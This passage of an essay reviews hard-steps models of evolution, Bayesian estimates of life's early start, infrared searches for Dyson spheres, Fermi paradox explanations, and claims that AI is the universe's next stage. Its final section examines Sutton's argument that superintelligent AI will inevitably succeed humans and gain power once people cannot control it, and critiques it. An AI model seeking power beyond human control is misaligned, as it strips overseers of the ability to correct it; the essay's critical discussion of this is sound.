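But this spacing is more even than we would expect from chance events. If five gaps were random as Carter's model assumes, then half the time the longest would be at least 14 times as long as the shortest. Only about 4 per cent of the time would it be no more than three times as long. The dates are uncertain, but one plausible explanation is that people choose candidate steps that are already well spaced, much as they do when they list milestones. If so, the even spacing is not good evidence for hard steps.

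### What an early start can show

The origin of life is easier to study by itself, because we have some idea of when conditions first allowed it. Spiegel and Turner, whose warning about early life came up at the start, also worked out how strong the evidence is. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, the likelihood ratio in favour of life starting easily is roughly

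ratio = time in which life had to begin for us to be here / time it took

If life had 3 billion years to begin and took at most 200 million, the ratio of the two times is 15. On the most cautious assumptions, the times are 0.9 and 0.8 billion years, and the ratio is 1.1. The ratio would be 300 if life had begun within 10 million years of conditions allowing it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

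The conclusion also depends on the prior. Lineweaver and Davis had earlier concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of life starting was above 13 per cent. Spiegel and Turner found that this result came almost entirely from a prior that favoured high rates. They preferred a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten in the rate. With that prior, even the case with a ratio of 15 left a 12 per cent chance that life starts less than once per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, also concluded that the early start doesn't rule out life having begun only once in the universe's history.

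These calculations have to assume how long evolution needs to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated this time along with the rate at which life starts. If intelligence is slow to evolve, the ratio in favour of life starting quickly is T/(2L), where T is a habitable window of 5.3 billion years and L is the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the first evidence of life. If intelligence evolves faster, the ratio is higher, so these are minimum values:

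| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | L (billion years) | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 |

The last row comes from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Its ratio is only slightly above 10, the conventional threshold for strong evidence. Biologists estimated when the ancestor lived by comparing genes. If it lived 4.1 billion years ago instead, the ratio would again be 8.7. Kipping also warns that conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare.

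Some disagreement about the formula remains. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that earlier calculations took it as given that life began before the present, while Kipping uses the whole habitable window and counts our existence as part of the prior. The ratio therefore depends partly on what one treats as known.

Even if life starts easily, intelligence need not follow. Kipping estimated odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history were rerun. These odds only slightly favour rarity, and they don't support a trend towards intelligence.

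### Four transitions and a very wide prior

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew a much more pessimistic conclusion by modelling several transitions together. Their main example has four: the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that each transition, once possible, has a constant chance of happening per year. Their prior for each transition's average waiting time gave equal weight to every tenfold range between a bacterium's division time and 10^10 billion years.

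Taking the dates into account lowered this model's probability that more than one in a hundred planets like ours would produce intelligence from 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The model also gave an 89 per cent probability that fewer than one in 10^24 such planets would do so, in which case we could easily be alone in the observable universe.

The dates rule out fast transitions if the model is right. A step with an average wait of 100 million years would take a billion years or more only about once in 22,000 cases. But the dates can't rule out slow transitions, because observers exist only where every transition happened in time. The probability of waits of a trillion years or more therefore depends on the prior, and this prior gives them a lot of probability.

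Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit on a step's average wait is arbitrary, and calculate how low it would have to be to reverse the result. For the four-step model to give even odds that at least one planet in ten produces intelligence, the limit could be no more than about 4 billion years. They think a limit that low is unreasonable given how little we know. If a step needs a particular combination of independent features, each either present or absent, the expected search time doubles with each extra feature and quickly becomes enormous.

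This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it applies only if evolution has to find the whole combination by luck. Natural selection can work much faster when each part is useful by itself. The main disagreement is about which of these happened with cells and language, and the dates can't settle it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also set aside the Self-Indication Assumption, which would make intelligence likely in their model, as it did in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison.

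### Waiting for oxygen

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question the premise behind all these calculations. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily partly because he found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed it. Geologists can point to low oxygen, since for most of Earth's history there was too little for humans to survive.

Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans need 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached these levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the Earth's history so far. The first eukaryotes needed far less oxygen, at most about 0.4 per cent of today's level, but the atmosphere probably lacked even that for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared late because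 the conditions they needed did not exist earlier.

Carter's formula gives a very different answer for this shorter window. If it opened 400 million years ago and closes in a billion years, T is 1.4 billion years and n is only 0.4. We would have arrived 29 per cent of the way through, so we wouldn't need a chain of hard steps to explain the timing. This removes much of Carter's reason for believing in hard steps, but it doesn't show that there are none, because a single very hard step after the oxygen rose would also finish that early 29 per cent of the time.

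Each candidate step seems to have happened only once, which also needs explaining. Mills and colleagues suggest that some happened several times but only one lineage survived. The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily we could miss the lineages that died out. About 100 million years ago, it acquired a photosynthetic compartment from a bacterium, much as the ancestors of plants did over a billion years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If such a small group had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about it.

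A successful lineage might also prevent similar ones from arising. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any that were starting to evolve the same ability. By filling the air with oxygen, they also destroyed the conditions in which life began. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder" in *The Cosmic Zoo*, which argues that complex life is nearly inevitable once life exists. They also apply the idea to the origin of life. All living things share the same basic chemistry, which could mean that life began only once, that the first life used up the raw materials for any other, or that this chemistry works best.

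These explanations are plausible, but they make uniqueness almost useless as evidence that a step was hard. If an easy step and a hard step would both leave a single surviving lineage, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Living things made the oxygen. Carter replied to the oxygen objection in 2007 that if the rise in oxygen depended on a hard step, such as photosynthesis, the delay would itself be a result of that step being improbable. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, the rise was probably only a matter of time. But oxygen can't explain why photosynthesis took so long to evolve, and the other explanations, such as very hot early oceans or too little land, are disputed. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the hard-steps model would survive if the changes to the Earth itself were improbable. They present their account as an alternative and do not claim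 to have refuted Carter.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which two late transitions had to wait for oxygen. This version made fast transitions more likely, but still gave a probability of over 60 per cent that fewer than one planet in 10^12 would produce intelligence. It uses the same very wide prior, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the steps were easy.

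Researchers still use both approaches. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the criticism by Mills and colleagues to defend using a simpler model of how civilizations spread. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) looks for bottlenecks and focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps Carter first suggested.

### Findings that could separate luck from waiting

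A second, independent origin of life, for example on Mars, would be the clearest result, because our existence doesn't depend on it. Scientists would first have to show that meteorites had not carried life between the planets. Evidence that life on Earth began even earlier would help less, unless it began within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable.

Extinct parallel lineages would also be strong evidence, but they are harder to recognise. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils between 2.5 and 0.54 billion years old, which palaeontologists usually classify as early eukaryotes, might be organisms that arose from separate mergers between simpler cells. If someone could prove this, the origin of complex cells would no longer look like a hard step. Failing to find such fossils would prove little, since most small groups of microbes leave no trace.

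Geologists can also compare the date of each step with the date when conditions first allowed it. Environmental delay would be a good explanation if animals appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them, but not if the oxygen had already been there for a billion years. Estimates of the ancient oxygen level and of how much the first animals needed are still too uncertain to tell which is true.

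Telescopes may eventually provide many more cases. If Mills and colleagues are right, and other planets develop much as the Earth did, atmospheres like those of the early, middle and recent Earth should all be common on Earth-like planets, and which one a planet has should depend partly on its age. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, most planets with life should still have atmospheres like the early Earth's.

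Red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, offer another test. Some last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. With four hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be more than a billion (200^4) times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence. Nearly all observers should then live around red dwarfs, unless something makes planets there unsuitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that these planets are very bad places for complex life. If astronomers found that they were good places, it would be hard to reconcile several hard steps with the fact that we live around a star like the Sun. That fact would be less surprising if intelligence evolved easily, because even short-lived planets would then produce it.

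Most of these tests concern the earlier steps. Life and oxygen could be common throughout the galaxy even if human-like intelligence is extremely rare. The most direct evidence about that last step would be another technological civilization.

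## Searches for other civilizations as a test of the trend

If the universe tends to produce intelligence that grows vast, it has had plenty of time to do so. Many stars in our galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so travellers moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued from the absence of visitors that nobody else lives in the galaxy. Astronomers call the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the lack of evidence for them the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

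If a civilization uses enough energy, telescopes should be able to detect it from far away, even if it never visits us and doesn't want to be found.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilization uses all the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses most of the starlight in its galaxy. Carl Sagan added a formula for the values in between:

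K = (log10 P - 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, so Type I is 10^16 watts, Type II is 10^26 and Type III is 10^36. Humanity's 20 trillion watts give a value of 0.73.

We would need 500 times as much power as we use now to reach Type I. If our energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, we would reach Type I in about 310 years and Type II in about 1,500. The same growth would make us Type III in about 2,600 years, which is impossible because light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy.

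The scale measures power rather than intelligence, so an efficient civilization scores low. Chaisson's energy rate density has the same weakness. Astronomers use the scale because they can look for power use.

### Why a captured star glows in the infrared

In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with energy collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. The collectors would absorb starlight and use it to run machines, and the machines would turn the energy into heat. If the heat stayed inside, the structure would get hotter until it gave off as much power as it took in. For a complete sphere that radiates outwards, the temperature at which this happens is

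T = (L / (4πR²σ))^(1/4)

L is the star's power, R is the sphere's radius and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Around the Sun, a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would reach about 394 kelvins, and one with 1.7 times that radius would reach about 300. Sunlight is strongest at a wavelength of about half a micrometre, while a surface at 300 kelvins radiates most strongly at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. The star would therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

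Reusing the energy in cooler outer layers would shift the glow to longer wavelengths without reducing the total power. A civilization could avoid glowing only by storing the energy or releasing it in another form, such as a narrow beam pointed away from us.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

A Type III civilization would make a whole galaxy glow this way. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. Stars dominate a galaxy's light at the two shorter wavelengths, and waste heat would show up at the two longer ones. The survey covered about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind.

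None of the galaxies that Griffith and colleagues examined could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat at 100 to 600 kelvins, and only 50 gave off enough infrared to be turning more than half. Those 50 appear to be dusty galaxies, many of them forming stars quickly, although the team had not checked every one rigorously. If a civilization got its energy from something other than starlight, the limit is much weaker, and its waste heat could be up to 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

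Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used infrared measurements to calculate the most waste heat that each of 19,617 nearby galaxies could be producing. For a typical galaxy, the limit was 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the Milky Way's starlight, depending on the temperature of the heat. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most one in about 6,200 nearby galaxies produces waste heat at around 300 kelvins equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's starlight.

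This second figure is less secure than it looks. It relies on the rule that if none of N galaxies has some feature, the true share is probably below 3/N. But Huang and colleagues included only galaxies whose infrared was too faint for that much waste heat in N, so a galaxy that had it could never have been counted. Their figures imply that N was about 18,600, which leaves roughly 1,000 galaxies that might exceed the threshold. Dust is by far the most likely explanation for the infrared from those galaxies, but the limit assumes that this explanation is correct.

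How much these surveys count against a cosmic trend depends on how often the trend is supposed to succeed. If it had produced a Type III civilization with this much waste heat in one galaxy in a thousand, we would expect a survey of 100,000 galaxies to find about 100, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 10^43. At one galaxy in a million, the chance of finding none would be about 90 per cent, so finding none would be very weak evidence against the trend. The surveys therefore rule out a trend that usually produces starlight-capturing civilizations within the present age of the universe. They are only weak evidence against a trend that rarely succeeds or takes longer, and advocates of a cosmic trend seldom give a rate.

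### Seven stars out of five million

Searches of individual stars in our galaxy can detect much smaller civilizations, but many natural objects can be mistaken for them. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined measurements from WISE, the Gaia satellite and a ground-based infrared survey. They modelled how ordinary stars would look if collectors at 100 to 700 kelvins covered at least 10 per cent of each star, and searched for real stars that matched any of the 220,745 resulting models.

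| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) | about 5,000,000 |
| Detected at both of WISE's longer wavelengths | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| Passed checks for youth, variability and poor data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection of the images by eye | 7 |

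All seven stars were red dwarfs. A more detailed fit suggested collectors at 100 to 275 kelvins covering 3 to 16 per cent of each star. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these showed no clear signs of youth.

The main suspected cause was light from objects behind the stars. At its longer wavelengths, WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. It suggested that distant galaxies full of hot dust, which are faint in visible light but bright in the infrared, could explain all seven candidates.

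Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) then observed the source near G with networks of radio telescopes. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, they report a compact core with a brightness temperature of more than 100 million kelvins, which is typical of a galaxy with an active black hole. The longer-wavelength infrared light also came from the direction of this galaxy, and they detected no radio waves from the star.

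Two papers in July 2026 dealt with most of the others, along with three candidates added later (H, I and J). *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared each star's exact position with the centre of its infrared light and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which can separate objects that WISE cannot. Collectors as warm as those proposed would have to be within about 0.01 arcseconds of these stars, but Webb showed that the extra infrared came from galaxies centred about 1 arcsecond away.

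| Candidate | Follow-up evidence | Background galaxy? |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra of a galaxy beside each star | Yes |
| G | Active galaxy seen by radio telescopes | Yes |
| B, C | Infrared comes from a faint source 3 to 4 arcseconds away | Very likely |
| A | Radio source almost directly behind the star | Probably |
| F, H, J | Marginal offsets or faint neighbours | Possibly |
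| I | No obvious sign | Unknown |

Candidate D had also looked clean in the archives until Webb observed it, so the lack of evidence against I is not very encouraging.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 team had expected so little contamination. The team estimated that each star had about a 1 in 85,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy, and multiplied this by the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections to get two or three cases. But some of those stars may have been detected in the infrared only because a galaxy was behind them, so the calculation should include all five million stars, which gives about 60. The true number should be lower, because the other checks would catch many of these. Still, an alignment that is very unlikely for any one star was almost certain to occur somewhere in such a large sample, and the search was designed to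 select the stars where it had occurred.

An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars found that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 could have Dyson spheres of the kinds easiest to detect. These searches can miss collectors that are colder than 100 kelvins or cover only a small part of a star, and Gaia would not detect a completely enclosed star. A civilization that covered 10 per cent of a dim red dwarf would already rate about 1.8 on Sagan's version of the scale. Our solar panels fall short of enclosing the Sun by a factor of about 10^17, so the searches would have missed a civilization identical to ours around any of these stars.

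### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

Perhaps the mistake was to expect company in the first place. The usual argument for expecting it starts from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the share of those planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, the share of those that develop detectable technology, and the time for which a civilization remains detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor and get a large number.

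Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that single guesses hide how little we know. They give a simplified example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses, 0.1 each, gives a one in a billion chance of a civilization at any one star. With 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few draws with very large numbers of civilizations balance the many with hardly any.

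Our real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how often life starts. Sandberg and colleagues replaced each guess with a range of values, using their own reading of the science and, separately, the spread of published estimates. After accounting for the failure to detect other civilizations, they put the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for our galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. These ranges are wide because the results depend on assumptions about how thorough the searches have been and how readily civilizations would spread.

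These figures depend on how much probability the ranges give to extremely small values. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' very wide prior also included such values. But the main point needs only the modest assumption that there was a reasonable chance that life or intelligence is extremely rare. Anyone who accepts this should not be astonished by an empty sky.

Someone who believes in a universal trend towards intelligence can't use this explanation so easily. If the trend is real, life and intelligence should each appear on a fairly high share of planets, which rules out the very small values that made an empty galaxy unsurprising. The believer then faces the paradox again and has to explain why we see no other civilizations.

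### Hanson's expanding civilizations

Perhaps the vast civilizations exist but their light has not reached us. Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "loud" civilizations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson and his colleagues call the civilizations in their model "grabby" because these also stop new civilizations from arising in the territory they take.

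If intelligent life must pass through several unlikely "hard steps", it is most likely to evolve on the longest-lived planets, so most civilizations should arise long after ours. The grabby civilizations model would explain why we are early: civilizations that expand will eventually fill the universe, leaving no room for new ones to arise.

Three numbers describe the model, and the paper claims to estimate each to within roughly a factor of four:

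- **How steeply the rate of new civilizations rises with time.** It rises as t^n, where t is the age of the universe and n is related to the number of hard steps. The history of life suggests an n between about 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle value. With n = 6, the rate is 64 times as high when the universe is twice as old.
- **How common they are.** The model treats our own date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization, since we might become one. This sets the overall rate.
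- **How fast they expand.** We see none of them, which suggests that they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

The last estimate works because a fast civilization arrives soon after its light does. If it starts at a distance D and expands at speed v, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, we can see it coming for a time of

D/v - D/c

where c is the speed of light. At a distance of one billion light years, an expansion at half the speed of light would give us a billion years of warning, while one at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give only about 110 million. Fast expanders would therefore be visible to few observers before they arrived.

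The results imply that grabby civilizations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby.

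Intelligence would then be a strange kind of cosmic trend. It would be extremely unlikely to arise in any particular galaxy, but it would fill most of the universe by spreading from the few where it did. Surveys of 100,000 galaxies would have little chance of finding a civilization.

But nobody has observed a grabby civilization, and the case for them depends largely on humanity having appeared early. If there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than about 50 billion years, it would not be so odd for us to appear when we did. Both conditions are possible. Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps, and planets around the longest-lived red dwarfs may be bad places for complex life. The second estimate is also open to question, because humanity might never become grabby, in which case the date we appeared might not be typical of civilizations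 that do.

The model's estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand is based partly on the fact that we see none, so that fact can't also count as a successful prediction. A new search could look for the edges of their territory. If these civilizations expand more slowly than estimated and change their territory only subtly, the edges should appear as large circular arcs in the sky, but nobody has found any.

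### Intelligence that turns inwards

John Smart argues in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams that advanced intelligence everywhere moves into smaller and denser spaces instead of spreading through the galaxy. He calls this the transcension hypothesis. At the physical limit, such intelligence would live in something like a black hole. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so a mind there would see the outside universe age quickly and might soon, by its own clock, meet other civilizations that had done the same.

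His evidence is that the most complex networks on Earth have become increasingly local and miniaturised. People have made the parts of computer chips smaller for decades, for example. But total computing has grown much faster than the parts have shrunk, and humanity's energy use has risen as well. So far, people have used smaller components to do more while still using more energy and material, and a mind that could think with a gram of matter could still think more with a planet's worth.

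The hypothesis also has to apply almost without exception. If a million civilizations have arisen in our galaxy, each must have had at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of expanding for there to be at least even odds that none did. Smart compares the process to biological development, but bodies are not that reliable. Many people get cancer because some of their cells multiply when they shouldn't.

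Smart proposed some tests in a 2012 paper. Radio signals leaking from a young civilization should stop once it becomes advanced enough. Planets with signs of life should also be rarer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable region, where the oldest civilizations would already have left. The hypothesis therefore predicts more than silence, which counts in its favour. But exploding stars are also more common towards the centre of the galaxy and could make life rarer there, and no telescope can yet survey planets that far away for life. A radio signal could also stop because the civilization had destroyed itself or switched to cables.

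Smart also thinks that surviving civilizations become more ethical as their networks grow, which is harder to test. He admits that there is little science to prove or disprove such beliefs. When a reader asked whether the thesis could survive a collapse like Rome's, he replied that Rome's fall "was not much of a fall for the network", which makes it hard to know what he would count as a setback.

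In an older and more specific version of this idea, Lefebvre and Efremov suggest in *Cosmic Intelligence and Black Holes* that civilizations stop signalling because they expect to change into something entirely different, perhaps intelligent black holes. They predict that signals from such beings may contain two interleaved series of numbers that grow by the same factor, such as 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, and they report that astronomers had already found this pattern in X-ray flashes from the Rapid Burster star system.

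This is a real prediction, but the match is weak evidence for minds. Many natural vibrations die away by the same fraction with each swing, and if the upward and downward swings start at different sizes, their heights form this kind of double series. Lefebvre and Efremov also found the pattern by looking through published results on well-known X-ray sources, so we would need to know how many they checked without finding it.

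If civilizations are sleeping until the universe is colder, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes, they would want to stop stars from wasting fuel in the meantime. Nobody has seen any sign that this is happening.

Machines may also have spread through the galaxy without using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that waste-heat searches count against loud Type III civilizations but do not rule out quiet machines. This is true, but every group of machines would have to stay quiet for billions of years, even though any group that built more collectors could build more machines.

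Quiet machines might still have left something in our solar system. The same paper cites a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search photographs of the Moon for alien artefacts, which could survive for a very long time because the Moon has no weather. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of the surface in enough detail to show objects a few metres across. Finding an artefact would be decisive evidence of another civilization, but finding nothing would rule out only fairly large objects not buried by dust.

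## Artificial intelligence as the next stage of the universe

Some people who build AI expect it to spread through the galaxy, and they place their work in a sequence that began with the Big Bang. They give almost the same account of the past but disagree about what comes next.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and that life is now giving rise to designed beings. He calls this one of the four great stages of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton expects designed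 minds to be different because their designers will understand them and so be able to change them. He also expects the machines to then design other machines.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had asked whether accelerating history might just reflect how people remember the past, also thinks the universe is about to take a great step. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he compares AI to the origin of life and says that "the universe wants to become intelligent". In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that AI will leave the Earth because nearly all matter and energy is in space, and machines that want to build more machines will go there. He is right about the resources, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But the argument depends on what the machines want, and his claim about the universe doesn't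 support it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). A chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, treats AI as a major evolutionary transition, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Such transitions have three features:

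1. Things that once reproduced independently combine into something that can reproduce only as a whole.
2. The parts divide the work between them.
3. New ways of storing and passing on information appear.

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, are a good example because they descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive alone. AI fits the first feature badly, because people can still have children without it and no AI ever reproduced independently. Agüera y Arcas replies that city dwellers already depend on machines so heavily that many would die if all electronics failed. But they depend mostly on electricity and ordinary computers. He also varies in how firmly he makes his claim, writing that AI "marks" a transition, then that it "may represent" one, and in a note that he expects it to qualify soon.

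### Sutton's four premises

Sutton thinks that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us. He gives four premises:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

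The first premise is true today, but it doesn't show that nobody could stop or limit AI. Governments phased out ozone-destroying gases without agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton could fairly answer that AI is much harder to give up, because whoever breaks an agreement to limit it might gain an enormous advantage.

The second premise is reasonable, since brains are made of ordinary matter. Engineers may not need to understand intelligence to build it. They train today's systems on huge amounts of data and often can't explain how a system reached its answer. This makes the third premise more plausible, but it counts against Sutton's claim that we will understand the minds we design.

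The fourth premise is the weakest. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees in large part because humans are more intelligent, but within human societies the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful. The owners of a very intelligent machine might also keep the power for themselves. The premise holds only if machines have aims of their own and people cannot control them indefinitely.

Patel accepts all four premises. A more doubtful reader might give each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true would then be about 41 per cent. Sutton's conclusion is broad enough to include a world run by people with brain implants.

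Sutton discusses the stages of the universe, including dust, stars and replicators, only after his four premises, when he considers how we should feel about succession. None of the premises refers to these stages, so the argument would be just as strong if the Earth were the only place where anything interesting had ever happened.

### From a sequence to its next member

The sequence is poor evidence about what comes next. Gravity made the stars, nuclear fusion made the heavier elements, and natural selection made animals, so knowing how one step happened does not tell us whether another will follow. The steps also look reliable only because we trace them backwards from ourselves. We know of life on only one of the Sun's eight planets, and on Mercury the sequence stopped once the planet had formed.

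People who describe the same past predict different futures. Teilhard expected human minds to unite, and Kurzweil's fifth epoch is a merger of people with machines. Sutton expects AI to succeed humans. Agüera y Arcas expects a partnership in which the older forms survive, as bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, he and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton discuss how each new phase of complexity keeps what came before. If the same past supports all four predictions, it gives us no reason to prefer one over the others.

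A shared mechanism would make the inference much stronger, and Agüera y Arcas offers one: better learners become better at learning how to learn, so each transition should bring on the next one sooner. This is a plausible account of why culture changes faster than genes, but it cannot explain how dust became stars. The dates also support it less than he suggests. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of eight transitions ends with language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities, the Industrial Revolution and now AI, all from roughly the last 12,000 years. With those additions, transitions will appear to come faster towards the present even if evolution is not speeding up.

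### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos claims to have found a physical law behind the whole sequence. Building on Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, he says the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On this view, life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing so, and e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations.

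*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on England's work, accepts his mathematics but argues that it doesn't support this conclusion. England compares the chances of a system ending up in two different states, and the answer depends on four things:

- how close each state is to equilibrium
- how easily the system could get back from each state to where it started
- how much energy the system gives off as heat, on average, on the way to each state
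- how much that amount varies from one route to another

Only the third factor favours states that use more energy, and the others can outweigh it. The second includes the speed of every chemical reaction involved, so we could calculate it for a planet only if we already knew most of what we wanted to learn from the theory.

The essay's example of a tree shows the problem. A tree absorbs sunlight and eventually turns it into heat, but bare soil would do the same. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total and radiates that energy back into space without any life. In addition, England's theory applies to systems driven by an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe has no such source.

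### Whether to welcome it

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that if AI is the inevitable next big step of the universe, "it should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Schmidhuber thinks it is a privilege to be alive at the start of this step.

Neither attitude follows from the forecast. For most of history, a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up, and nobody should have welcomed that. A reader of Jezos's post made the same point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. A physical law such as gravity also operates whether or not people support it, so if e/acc can speed the process up and its opponents can slow it down, physics has not settled the outcome.

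Patel responds that if we knew the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power, even though they would be human, and that a Russian who wanted the tsar gone would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming. Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, that the present world is pretty bad, and that it is presumptuous for one species on one planet to decide how the future must go.

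These are reasons for modesty, but they don't show that any particular successor would be good. Sutton himself says that succession could turn out well or badly, so even if he is right that it is inevitable, that gives us no guidance about what we can still affect. He also says that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because a succession that nobody can stop doesn't need anyone's agreement.

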